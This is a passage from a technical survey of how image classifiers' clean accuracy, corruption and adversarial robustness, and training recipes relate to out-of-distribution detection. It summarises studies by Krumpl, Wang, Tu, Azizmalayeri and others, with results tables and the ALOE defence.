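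Wang and colleagues report that accuracy and out-of-distribution detection are positively related on small datasets and inversely related on large ones. If the inverse relation holds, more accurate ImageNet classifiers would tend to be worse detectors. They state the finding in a single sentence, give no correlation coefficient, and compare only three training methods.

The methods are ordinary training, outlier exposure and ARPL+CS, which learns a "reciprocal point" for each class to represent everything outside the class. On small datasets, they gave these results with the MLS. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then AUROC, both in percent.

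| Familiar and novel classes | Ordinary | ARPL+CS | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of CIFAR-10; six other datasets | 95.5 / 94.4 | 91.0 / 95.1 | 94.2 / 98.6 |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes; the other four | 97.1 / 92.5 | 97.0 / 93.2 | 97.8 / 96.3 |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes; ten from CIFAR-100 | 96.6 / 95.6 | 96.8 / 96.6 | 98.3 / 99.3 |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes; fifty from CIFAR-100 | 96.8 / 91.8 | 96.7 / 94.7 | 97.9 / 98.7 |
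| 20 TinyImageNet classes; the other 180 | 83.4 / 81.3 | 86.9 / 84.8 | 83.4 / 80.2 |

Even on small datasets, the positive relation between accuracy and detection depends on the test. In the last four rows, the most accurate method is also the best detector, but in the first row it is the worst, and the correlation across the three methods is close to zero.

On large datasets, when two methods differ only slightly in accuracy, the more accurate one can be either the better or the worse detector. Vaze and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version of ARPL on four larger benchmarks, where the two methods' accuracy never differed by more than 0.6 points. The more accurate method was the better detector on birds and aircraft but the worse one on ImageNet and a set of car models.

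Outlier exposure further complicates the comparison because it trains models directly for detection. Wang and colleagues found that it works well when the extra training images resemble the novel test images, as they did for the small datasets but often not for the large ones. This difference could change the apparent relation between accuracy and detection even if accuracy has no effect on detection. Galil's 525 ImageNet models, most of which had no special training for detection, are much stronger evidence about large datasets, and they show a positive relation.

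Readers could also mistake some of Wang's results for measures of robustness. Wang reports 67.9% for ImageNet-C and 86.7% for ImageNet-R with ordinary training and the MLS. These are AUROCs for telling altered pictures from ordinary ones, so a high figure means that the detector flags familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, not that the classifier labels them correctly.

### Robustness and detection in the same models

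All the correlations so far use clean accuracy as the predictor. Most surveys do the same, so they seldom test whether a classifier that is more accurate on blurred images or sketches is also better at rejecting novel classes. None of the surveys discussed here plots accuracy on ImageNet-C against AUROC on novel classes.

In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2023), Tu, Deng and Gedeon measured both in-distribution robustness and out-of-distribution detection in the same models. They tested 83 versions of CLIP, 32 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, along with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. To measure robustness, they used labels describing how each ImageNet test picture is unusual, for example in its pose, background, colour or texture. For ten such factors, they compared each model's accuracy on the affected pictures with the accuracy expected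 from its overall score.

CLIP models were more robust than the others on six factors, including colour, texture and shape. They were less robust when the object had an unusual pose or was only partly visible. Because one model can be more robust than another to some changes of appearance and less robust to others, a single correlation between "robustness" and detection would be hard to interpret.

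The detection tests used five sets of novel images: plants, textures, two collections of scenes, and ImageNet-O. Among CLIP models trained on the same source of images and captions, without fine-tuning, higher ImageNet accuracy correlated with better detection. The correlation was weaker among ordinary ImageNet classifiers and unclear among CLIP models fine-tuned only on ImageNet.

CLIP models trained on WIT, the dataset used to train the original CLIP, detected out-of-distribution images better on three of the five datasets than equally accurate models trained on LAION's web images. Neither group was consistently more robust. The WIT models handled unusual poses and backgrounds better, while the LAION models handled unusual shapes better.

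Fine-tuning showed even more clearly that accuracy and detection do not always improve together. It made CLIP more accurate on ImageNet, but some fine-tuned models were worse at detecting novel images than CLIP models without fine-tuning. Models with an extra stage of fine-tuning on about 12,000 ImageNet classes were no more accurate than those without it, but they detected novel images better on all five sets. Tu and colleagues do not determine the cause, but it may be leakage, since the extra classes may include some that the tests count as novel.

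In one case, accuracy and out-of-distribution detection moved in opposite directions without any change to the network. CLIP's developers describe each class with 80 differently worded phrases and average the results. Using only five phrases lowered accuracy but improved detection on one of the scene collections.

Tu and colleagues plotted robustness and detection each against overall accuracy, but not against each other. Plotting their measurements that way could show how robustness and detection are related more directly than their published analysis does.

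A more recent study has the same limitation on a smaller scale. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, follow an image's features from layer to layer and measure how far they stray from the usual path for the predicted class. Adding this measure to the Mahalanobis++ score lowered FPR95 in 131 of 152 comparisons. They tested detection with 38 networks, but accuracy on altered images with only six of them.

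Six networks are too few for a useful correlation, since Spearman's correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Any correlation between robustness and detection would also depend heavily on CLIP. In one robustness test, a linear classifier is trained on three of four styles (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested on the fourth. Averaged over the four styles, CLIP's accuracy was 95%, while the other five networks scored between 62% and 70%. CLIP was trained on captioned web pictures, probably including many drawings.

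De la Jara and colleagues found that information from a model's internal layers can help with out-of-distribution detection without helping with classification. For CLIP, using an image's path through the layers improved detection on every benchmark with two of the scores, but using information from the layers to classify household objects in new styles slightly lowered average accuracy. For ResNet-50, information from the layers helped with both tasks.

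### Can clean accuracy stand in for robustness?

Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on some altered test sets very well, so one might hope to get from robustness to detection in two steps. Correlations don't always combine in this way. If clean accuracy has a correlation of a with shifted accuracy and of b with AUROC, the correlation between shifted accuracy and AUROC must lie in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

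Suppose the correlation between clean accuracy and out-of-distribution detection, b, is 0.65, as in Galil's survey. On ImageNet-V2, clean accuracy explained 99.6% of the variance, so its correlation with robustness, a, is about 0.998. The correlation between robustness and detection would then be between 0.60 and 0.70. The two-step argument therefore works for ImageNet-V2, although it combines figures from different models and different kinds of correlation. But ImageNet-V2 consists of ordinary photographs, so it tests very little of what most people mean by robustness. If a were 0.8 for some harsher change, the range would be 0.06 to 0.98, from almost no link to an almost perfect one.

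The surveys are therefore least informative about the most interesting models here, those that are unusually robust for their clean accuracy. For example, if two classifiers both label 80% of clean photos correctly, but one labels 60% of sketches correctly and the other 40%, a prediction based on clean accuracy gives both the same AUROC.

### Differences that come together

Published models also differ in design, size and pretraining data all at once, and any of these could improve both accuracy and detection.

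Suppose two classifiers trained only on ImageNet have accuracies of 76% and 80%, and two with extra pretraining have accuracies of 82% and 86%. If the first two both have an AUROC of 75% for out-of-distribution detection and the other two both have 82%, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across all four models is 0.83, even though accuracy makes no difference to detection within either pair. Raising a model's accuracy from 76% to 80% would therefore not improve detection, despite the high correlation.

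Pooling different kinds of models can also hide a relation that holds within one kind. Vaze and colleagues found a closer link within the ResNet family than across designs, and Tu and colleagues found separate trends for CLIP models from different training sources. The relation between model size and detection also depends on design. Across Galil's 525 models, the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.45 with detection performance. The correlation was 0.94 among Swin transformers but strongly negative in a few small families, where larger models were worse at detection.

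Statistical adjustment can help only if the survey contains enough models that differ in one respect and match in the others. If every large model also has extra pretraining, adjustment cannot separate the effects of size and pretraining. Researchers then have to train the missing combinations, or at least hold the design and data fixed, as Krumpl and colleagues did with their 56 models.

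## Experiments that vary the training

Krumpl and colleagues used their 56 networks to measure how image augmentation, the loss function and the length of training affect out-of-distribution detection. All 56 are ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, so the architecture and training set stay fixed. None was trained to detect novel classes.

One network is the original ResNet-50, the baseline. Fifteen were trained adversarially, 22 on images altered in various ways, seven with methods that first learn by comparing images, and ten with modern recipes that combine many small improvements. The last network keeps its spatial filters at random values.

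Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network. They chose any adjustable settings separately for each network, so a poor result can't be blamed on settings tuned for a different one. Five of the eight novel sets are the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of the OpenOOD test. The other three contain handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and artificial images that imitate problems such as a failed sensor.

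### Detection rises with accuracy, then falls

The earlier surveys mostly found that more accurate classifiers were better detectors. Krumpl and colleagues found this only up to the baseline's accuracy of 76.19%, where the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Above the baseline, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.082. Over all the networks it was 0.04, so a developer could predict almost nothing about a network's AUROC from its accuracy alone.

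The coefficients are small partly because they pool results from different detectors and novel sets. A weak detector or a hard test set scatters the points whatever the network's accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues also publish each network's average over all 21 detectors and eight sets, which show a clearer pattern. The averages' rank correlation with accuracy works out at 0.76 for the 30 networks at or below the baseline's accuracy, and at −0.58 for the 27 at or above it.

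The decline in percentage points is modest for most networks. The baseline has an average AUROC of 89.1%, and the median for the 27 networks is 86.7%. A few do much worse. The most accurate network of all, trained with a recipe called TorchVision 2, labels 80.9% of ordinary photographs correctly but has an average AUROC of 74.3%, the second lowest of the 56.

Accuracy itself probably doesn't lower detection. Eight of the networks have nearly equal accuracies, between 77.37% and 77.69%, but their average AUROCs range from 79.0% to 89.7%, so the recipe clearly matters when accuracy is held constant. Adversarially trained networks also account for most of the rise on the other side of the baseline. Within the other families of recipe, Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and AUROC.

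The calibration argument predicts that better-calibrated classifiers should be better detectors, which can be tested on the same networks. Krumpl and colleagues measured each network's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate. The correlation between this error and AUROC was −0.17, so better calibration went with slightly better detection, but adversarial training again produced most of the trend. One of the modern recipes, timm D, has a lower calibration error than the baseline (3.0% against 3.6%), but its AUROC is almost six points lower.

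### Recipes built to resist corruption

Several of the 56 recipes were designed to keep a classifier accurate on corrupted pictures:

- AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of a picture and penalises the network if its output changes.
- DeepAugment passes pictures through an image-processing network whose weights have been randomly disturbed.
- PRIME draws random distortions of colour, shape and spatial frequency.
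- NoisyMix combines blended pictures with added noise.
- OpticsAugment imitates the blur of imperfect lenses.

PixMix mixes training photographs with fractals and other intricate pictures. For example, it takes a photo of a husky, or an altered copy of it, and adds or multiplies in a fractal. It may repeat this a few times with other pictures. The label remains "husky", so the network has to recognize the dog despite complicated structure that random noise lacks. Outlier exposure, by contrast, would show the network a fractal by itself and train it to be uncertain.

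Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues introduced PixMix in 2022 in a paper whose title promises that such "dreamlike pictures" will "comprehensively improve safety measures". Their measures included both robustness to corruption and the detection of unfamiliar images, and they reported gains on both. Averaged over many detectors, the published PixMix networks do not show the second gain:

| Recipe | Clean accuracy | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 (lower is better) |
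|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2 | 89.1 | 42.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 | 40.8 |
| OpticsAugment | 74.3 | 88.9 | 41.1 |
| PRIME | 77.0 | 88.6 | 44.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.9 | 88.6 | 41.1 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.4 | 88.1 | 44.6 |
| DeepAugment | 76.8 | 88.0 | 45.7 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.2 | 87.3 | 46.5 |
| NoisyMix | 77.1 | 86.4 | 50.7 |

Training a network to resist corruption generally did not make it better at detecting novel classes. Only AugMix has a higher AUROC than the baseline, and the average for the eight robust networks is 0.9 points lower. The changes are small. These AUROCs are averages over 21 detectors, so PixMix may still help with a particular one.

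Some of the differences could be due to chance. Four networks in the adversarial series were trained with no attacks or extremely weak ones (budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05), so their training was nearly identical. Their AUROCs are 88.9%, 88.5%, 88.4% and 88.9%. A difference of half a point therefore means little, and AugMix's lead of 0.65 points is only slightly larger. NoisyMix's loss of 2.7 points is harder to attribute to chance.

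Krumpl and colleagues do not report corruption error for any of the 56 networks. Taking the figures from each recipe's own paper would be risky, because the same recipe can produce different networks. The table has two versions of PixMix, for example, and the one trained for longer is more accurate but worse at detection. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, also warn against copying published scores, because they found that some researchers had prepared the test images inconsistently.

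One study tested 48 ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C and other altered image sets, using the same software and preparation throughout. Krumpl and colleagues adapted their networks from that collection. Matching the two sets of results network by network would give the correlation between corruption robustness and out-of-distribution detection, which the surveys of published models lack.

Gavrikov and Keuper found that TorchVision 2 was the most accurate of the 48 networks on ImageNet-A, which tests whether a network can name familiar objects in difficult photographs. But it is close to the worst of them at detecting novel objects. ImageNet-A's bias against the original ResNet-50 can't explain TorchVision 2's low AUROC.

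Training with OpticsAugment lowered clean accuracy by two points and barely changed AUROC, though the detection tests included no blurred pictures of familiar classes. This result is relevant to the developer who adds blurred pictures to the training data in the hope of rejecting more foxes.

Another set of training recipes resembles the example of the horse and the zebra, in which a classifier that ignored texture could not tell the two apart. Researchers made pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. They trained one ResNet-50 to favour shape and another to favour texture. The shape-biased network was more accurate (76.3% against 75.3%) but had a lower AUROC (88.3% against 89.0%). This fits the example, but the support is weak because there was one network of each kind and the gap is close to the noise.

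### Softer labels and shorter features

The recipes that hurt detection most have something in common. Many of them train the network on labels that are deliberately less than certain.

Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportion. If the blend is 70% husky and 30% beagle, the correct output is a probability of 0.7 for husky and 0.3 for beagle. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and weights the two labels by the area each picture covers. Label smoothing changes only the label, taking a little probability away from the correct class and spreading it over all the classes.

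Softer labels change the logits that training aims for. With an ordinary label, the correct class has a target probability of 1, which softmax can only approach, so the network can always lower its loss by moving the correct logit further above the rest. Suppose instead that label smoothing spreads 10% of the probability evenly over ImageNet's thousand classes. The correct class then has a target of 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001. The ideal gap between the correct logit and the others is

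ln(0.9001 / 0.0001) = 9.1

Widening the gap beyond 9.1 raises the loss, which weakens the incentive to lengthen the features of familiar images. Vaze and colleagues had linked longer features for these images to better detection.

Krumpl and colleagues examined four networks closely and found shorter feature vectors in all three that were trained with softer labels. The figures for MLS and ReAct measure how well each method distinguishes ImageNet photographs from iNaturalist photographs of plants.

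| Network | Clean accuracy | Average feature length (TorchVision 2 = 1) | FPR95 with MLS | FPR95 with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2 | 2.91 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 2.22 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 1.40 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 1.00 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

As accuracy rises, the feature vectors get shorter and both detectors get worse. The top logits also fall within a narrower range, where those of familiar and novel images overlap more.

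ReAct collapses because Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 progressively change the activation pattern it relies on. In the baseline, the average activation is nearly constant across features for familiar images, but lower and more erratic for novel ones. ReAct caps unusually strong features because of this difference, and once the pattern changes, the cap no longer removes what it was meant to remove.

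Krumpl and colleagues found that TorchVision 2's features have about a quarter of the baseline's total variance, but spread it over roughly twice as many effective dimensions and contain far more values close to zero. They describe the newer features as compressed, which covers only part of this result. Unlike TorchVision 2, Mixup reduces the number of effective dimensions.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing, because none of the four networks differs from the baseline by smoothing alone. TorchVision 2 combines smoothing with Mixup, CutMix, stronger image augmentation and weight averaging. The argument about the ideal gap makes it likely that smoothing contributes to the damage, but doesn't show how much.

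Softer labels also worsen calibration. Mixup raises the calibration error from 3.6% to 20.4%, and TorchVision 2 raises it to 41.3%. A network that is right 81% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 19 points on average, so most of TorchVision 2's error must be underconfidence. On the dog-breed site, such a network would give only modest probabilities for clear photographs of dogs, leaving a smaller range in which a photograph of the fox could score lower.

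### Detectors that suit some networks and not others

On the baseline, a developer should prefer ReAct to the MLS because it accepts about half as many plants. On TorchVision 2, ReAct accepts more than the MLS. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of choosing a detector depends on the network.

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to compare the size of this interaction with other influences. The method takes the variation in AUROC across all combinations of network, detector and category of novel image, and divides it into shares for each factor and each pair of factors.

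| Source of variation | Share of the variation in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Category of novel image | 34.2% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Everything else, including unexplained | 28.0% |

The pairing of network and detector accounts for more of the variation than the two do separately. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

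Detection with the MSP improves steeply as accuracy approaches the baseline. When accuracy rises above the baseline, detection with ReAct and SCALE gets markedly worse, while detection with GRAM hardly changes. GRAM computes products of features at many layers and checks whether they lie in the range seen in training, so it depends less on how strongly the last layer responds.

SCALE has the best average rank of the 21 detectors, at 5.2, but its results vary widely between networks. GRAM has an average rank of 6.5 and is more consistent, with an average loss of only 1.7 points of AUROC when it is moved from the baseline to another network. Many detectors, including SCALE and ReAct, perform best or nearly best on the baseline. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers developed these detectors on similar networks.

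They therefore regard the detectors that lead the standard benchmarks as usually a safe choice for a conventionally trained network. For a network trained with a heavily regularised recipe, they recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as the nearest-neighbour score or GRAM, or testing detectors on that network.

### Are detectors only finding mistakes?

More accurate classifiers may have a higher AUROC simply because they make fewer low-scoring mistakes on familiar images.

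Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund proposed this explanation in *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024). They trained classifiers on data with some wrong labels and tested how well out-of-distribution detectors worked with them. Accuracy and detection performance were strongly correlated, but almost all of the correlation came from in-distribution images that the classifiers got right. Their experiments used small datasets and varied the dataset and the network design together.

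Krumpl and colleagues repeated the test on their own networks. They split the familiar images into those the network labelled correctly and those it got wrong. They then measured how well a detector separated each group from the novel images, and the two groups from each other. The figures are average AUROCs in percent.

| Detector | Correct against wrong | Correct against novel | Wrong against novel |
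|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The explanation is largely right for the MSP, which detects the network's mistakes well but has trouble distinguishing misclassified familiar images from novel ones. GRAM detects mistakes no better than chance, yet it separates correctly classified and misclassified familiar images from novel ones equally well. A detector can therefore respond to novelty without responding to errors.

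The table also gives a rough idea of how much detection should improve just because a classifier makes fewer errors. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the overall AUROC is

a × AUROC(correct against novel) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong against novel)

If accuracy rises from 76% to 81% and nothing else changes, the MSP gains 0.05 × (90.7 − 67.7), or about 1.2 points. The nearest-neighbour score gains about 0.3 points and GRAM gains nothing. These gains are small compared with the differences between recipes, so a recipe can raise accuracy and still lower AUROC.

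Averaged over all 21 detectors, AUROC is about ten points higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. Both averages rise up to the baseline and fall beyond it, so misclassified in-distribution images can't fully explain this pattern. With Mixup and CutMix, however, AUROC is almost the same for both groups.

### Other designs and other losses

Using a single network design isolates the effect of training but leaves open whether other designs behave the same way. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, again trained only on ImageNet. The transformers were more accurate than most of the ResNet-50s but no better at detection. The nearest-neighbour score and GRAM still worked fairly well on them, but detectors that reshape the features did much worse than on the ResNet-50s. Four networks are too few to say whether detection also rises and falls with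 accuracy among transformers.

A developer can also replace the loss itself. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared four losses on a smaller network, ResNet-18, and trained each version five times:

- Cross-entropy rewards a high probability for the correct class.
- Prototype loss draws the features of each picture towards a learnt central point for its class.
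- Triplet loss takes two pictures of one class and one of another, and requires the matching pair to be closer together by a set margin.
- Average-precision loss rewards the network for ranking a class's own pictures above all others.

Each cell gives clean accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, in percent. ImageNet-200 is a version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
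|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0 / 88.2 / 91.0 | 77.1 / 80.9 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 83.5 / 91.2 |
| Prototype | 95.1 / 87.9 / 91.3 | 78.2 / 80.0 / 79.9 | 86.1 / 80.8 / 89.7 |
| Average precision | 94.9 / 88.8 / 92.3 | 77.2 / 79.3 / 77.7 | 86.7 / 82.5 / 90.5 |
| Triplet | 93.6 / 88.9 / 92.3 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 80.5 | 68.1 / 74.4 / 84.7 |

On CIFAR-10, ranking the training methods by near-OOD detection gives the exact reverse of ranking them by accuracy, although three of the accuracies are too close to distinguish statistically. On ImageNet-200, the two rankings nearly agree, mainly because triplet loss does badly at both tasks. Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite, a positive relation on small datasets and a negative one on large datasets. Each comparison includes only three or four training methods, so one unusual method can determine whether the relation is positive or negative.

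A large drop in accuracy does not necessarily hurt every kind of detection. On CIFAR-100, triplet loss is eight points less accurate than cross-entropy but detects far-OOD images equally well. Genç and colleagues recommend cross-entropy as the default because it is the most consistent of the four losses.

The triplet networks were scored by distance to the nearest training image, because triplet training produces no probabilities, and the other networks were scored by their softmax probabilities. Among the ResNet-50s, results depend heavily on which detector is paired with which network, so part of any difference between losses may come from the detector.

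### Predicting the right detector from the features

If the best detector depends on how training has arranged the features, measuring that arrangement might show which detector to use. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried this with measures of neural collapse, in which each class's features bunch around a single point late in training. When collapse is complete, these points are also equally far apart, and the last layer's weights line up with them.

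They computed eight such measures from each network's training images. Networks with similar measures tended to rank the detectors similarly, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on how the networks were trained. The association remained after controlling for accuracy on familiar images. Scores based on class centres or on the boundaries between classes worked better in networks with strong collapse, while scores based on gradients or on the overall shape of the feature cloud worked better where collapse was weak.

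Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted a separate logistic regression for each detector, which uses the eight measures to predict the probability that the detector will be among the best for that network. Every detector with a probability of at least one half goes on a shortlist. They fitted the regressions to VGG-13 networks and applied them unchanged to ResNet-18s. The method needs no novel pictures for the new network.

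A shortlist's regret is how much worse its best member performs than the best of all the detectors. Suppose lower scores are better, and the best detector scores 10, a fixed choice scores 14 and the best member of the shortlist scores 11. The regret is then 4 for the fixed choice and 1 for the shortlist, a reduction of 75%. Compared with using the strongest single detector everywhere, the shortlists reduced the average regret by 55% to 80%.

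That comparison favors the shortlist, because its regret is calculated as if the developer will pick its best member, whereas the alternative is a single detector. A shortlist containing every detector would have no regret and would be useless. The result still suggests that the measures help narrow the choice of detector, and that they carry over from one convolutional design to another. The cost metric comes from research on failure detection, so the percentages can't be compared with differences in AUROC.

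A network's features may also predict how well it will transfer to new classes, which Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) call "OOD performance" in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They train a network on one set of classes, such as CIFAR-10, freeze it, and train a new last layer to classify images from classes the network has never seen, such as those of CIFAR-100. The test involves no detector, and a high score means that the features separate the new classes from one another.

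Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the original classes differed markedly at this. The best predictors came from a formula for how many features a network needs to keep P classes separable:

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

D is roughly the number of dimensions over which each class spreads, R is the size of that spread, and Ψ, called utility, lies between 0 and 1. Halving D halves N, so a network that represents its classes in fewer dimensions makes the original task easier. But Chou and colleagues found that low D and low Ψ were associated with poor transfer. They suggest that these networks' features have become too specialised, as when a dog classifier keeps only the information that distinguishes breeds.

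They then compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet architectures, the second always more accurate than the first. Where the first set had higher D and Ψ, it transferred better despite its lower accuracy. This resembles the decline in detection beyond the ResNet-50 baseline, because in both cases newer, more accurate weights did worse on classes outside the training set.

The resemblance doesn't establish a common cause. TorchVision 2's features spread over more dimensions than the baseline's, not fewer, but that comparison pools all classes, while D describes each class separately.

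## Adversarial robustness and the detection of novel inputs

Adversarial training fits a classifier to altered copies of its training images, choosing the most damaging alteration each time. If f is the network, θ its weights, L its loss and δ an alteration no larger than a budget b, the developer looks for the weights that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ b of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximization finds the worst alteration of each image x, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the altered image the correct label y.

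Researchers usually limit δ in one of two ways. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each colour value, often at 8/255 of the full range. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so some values can change more if others change less.

The formula for adversarial training contains only familiar images, so an adversarially trained classifier might be better or worse at detecting ordinary photos of a class it was not trained on, such as foxes. A detector that works on ordinary photos might fail if someone alters them slightly.

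### Ordinary novel images

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) collected published classifiers that resist attacks and tested how well their MSP separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures. Many networks trained with an ℓ∞ limit on perturbations did this worse than an ordinary network, while those trained with an ℓ2 limit did it about as well. One robust network did better than the ordinary ones, but its developers had also trained it directly for detection under attack.

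The ℓ2 networks were more adversarially robust than ordinary networks and clearly more accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. However, they were generally no better at detecting novel classes.

In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers using three detection scores and four pairs of familiar and novel datasets. Adversarial training lowered the AUROC on unaltered images in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For example, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with the MSP fell from 87.9% to 79.3%. Both exceptions involved classifiers trained on CIFAR-100.

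Adversarial training seems to harm out-of-distribution detection less when the perturbation limit is smaller. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a limit of only 1/255. Adversarial training lowered the average AUROC from 91.6% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10, but hardly changed it on CIFAR-100 or on a set of traffic signs.

*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also examines how adversarial training affects detection, but mainly tests networks built to resist corruption, such as one trained with AugMix. These are poor substitutes for adversarially trained networks. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two leading corruption-resistant networks for CIFAR-10 and found that both had an accuracy of 1% or less under attack.

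### Lower accuracy and narrower margins

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) give this as one reason why adversarially trained classifiers make poor detectors. They also tested a variant of adversarial training that loses less accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it raised the AUROC of the MSP from 73.5% to 77.0%. The explanation also fits the results of Krumpl and colleagues, whose less accurate adversarially trained ImageNet networks were generally worse detectors.

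Lower accuracy probably explains only part of the loss, though. Several well-known adversarially trained networks label about 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95% for ordinary networks. If mistakes lowered the MSP's AUROC as much on CIFAR-10 as they did in the ImageNet experiment, a ten-point drop in accuracy would reduce AUROC by only about 2.3 points, far less than the 8.6 points Mirzaei and Mathis measured.

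Narrower margins, meaning smaller gaps between the highest logit and the next, could account for some of the rest. Adversarial training penalizes a large margin if an attack can turn it into a confident mistake, so the network learns a level of confidence that suits attacked images. The leading CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench labelled 92.2% of ordinary images correctly and 66.6% under attack. If its confidence matched its accuracy under attack, the network would be underconfident by about 26 percentage points on ordinary images.

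Suppose a classifier has three classes and the two lower logits are equal. Cutting the margin for a dog image from 8 to 2 reduces its top probability from 99.9% to 79%. A fox image with a margin of 1 gets 58%, so the two probabilities are now much closer. Shrinking every logit by the same factor wouldn't change the MLS ranking, so narrower margins harm detection only when they shrink more for familiar images than for novel ones.

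The calibration results fit this account. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞ networks were underconfident, with an average calibration error of 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Networks trained with an ℓ2 limit, whose detection didn't suffer, were sometimes better calibrated than ordinary ones. This is only a correlation, because the networks also differed in other ways.

### When someone alters the images

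An attacker can alter a fox photo so that a detector accepts it, or a dog photo so that the detector rejects it. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) describes an early test in which detectors caught close to 85% of ordinary novel images but missed up to 99.8% of altered ones.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered familiar images, novel images, or both, by at most 8/255. Before any alteration, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score separated CIFAR-10 from eight novel datasets with an average AUROC of 99.5%. This fell to 49.5%, about chance, when they altered only the novel images, and to 0.0%, a complete reversal of the correct ranking, when they altered both.

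Adversarially training the classifier improves detection under attack, but detection remains poor. With both kinds of image altered, an adversarially trained network using the MSP had an AUROC of 17.4%. In all 12 of Mirzaei and Mathis's comparisons, adversarial training raised the AUROC under attack but left it below 30%.

Protecting the label and protecting the detection score are different tasks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues showed this with OSAD, a defence that combines adversarial training with learning to reconstruct clean images:

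| Target of the alterations | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's label | 41.9% | 81.3% |
| The detection score | 77.7% | 54.4% |

A detector can therefore look robust if researchers test it only with alterations designed to change the label.

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) altered familiar images to fool the classifier and tested whether 16 post-hoc detectors would flag them. None did so reliably, and only two Mahalanobis-type scores had partial success. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the MLS had an AUROC of 0.12% under one standard attack, which means the altered images nearly always scored higher than ordinary ones. This is presumably because the attack had made the classifier very confident in a wrong label.

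Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such images. Chen and colleagues argue that it should accept them, because a slightly altered dog is still a dog. They also report that detectors flagged few images altered within a limit of 1/255, but this is weak evidence, since the results of Lorenz and colleagues suggest that detectors may be unable to recognise altered images. Their argument that the object is unchanged is stronger. *TriScore* (2026), by contrast, counts altered ImageNet photographs as inputs to reject, so the same response to an altered dog can count as correct in one benchmark and wrong in another.

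### ALOE: altering both kinds of image in training

To make detection itself robust, Chen and colleagues developed ALOE, which adds a second term to adversarial training. The second term uses a large collection of outside images and trains the network to give every class the same probability, even for the worst alteration of each image:

E_familiar[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ] + λ E_outside[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), uniform) ]

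They set λ to 0.5. The table compares ALOE with simpler methods at a limit of 1/255. Each cell gives the average AUROC in percent, first on unaltered images and then with both familiar and novel images altered.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6 / 10.3 | 71.9 / 2.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5 / 25.1 | 87.7 / 2.9 |
| Adversarial, familiar images only | 87.2 / 66.7 | 71.8 / 41.3 |
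| Adversarial, with unaltered outside images | 97.8 / 78.4 | 84.6 / 53.8 |
| ALOE | 98.3 / 91.3 | 83.7 / 61.2 |

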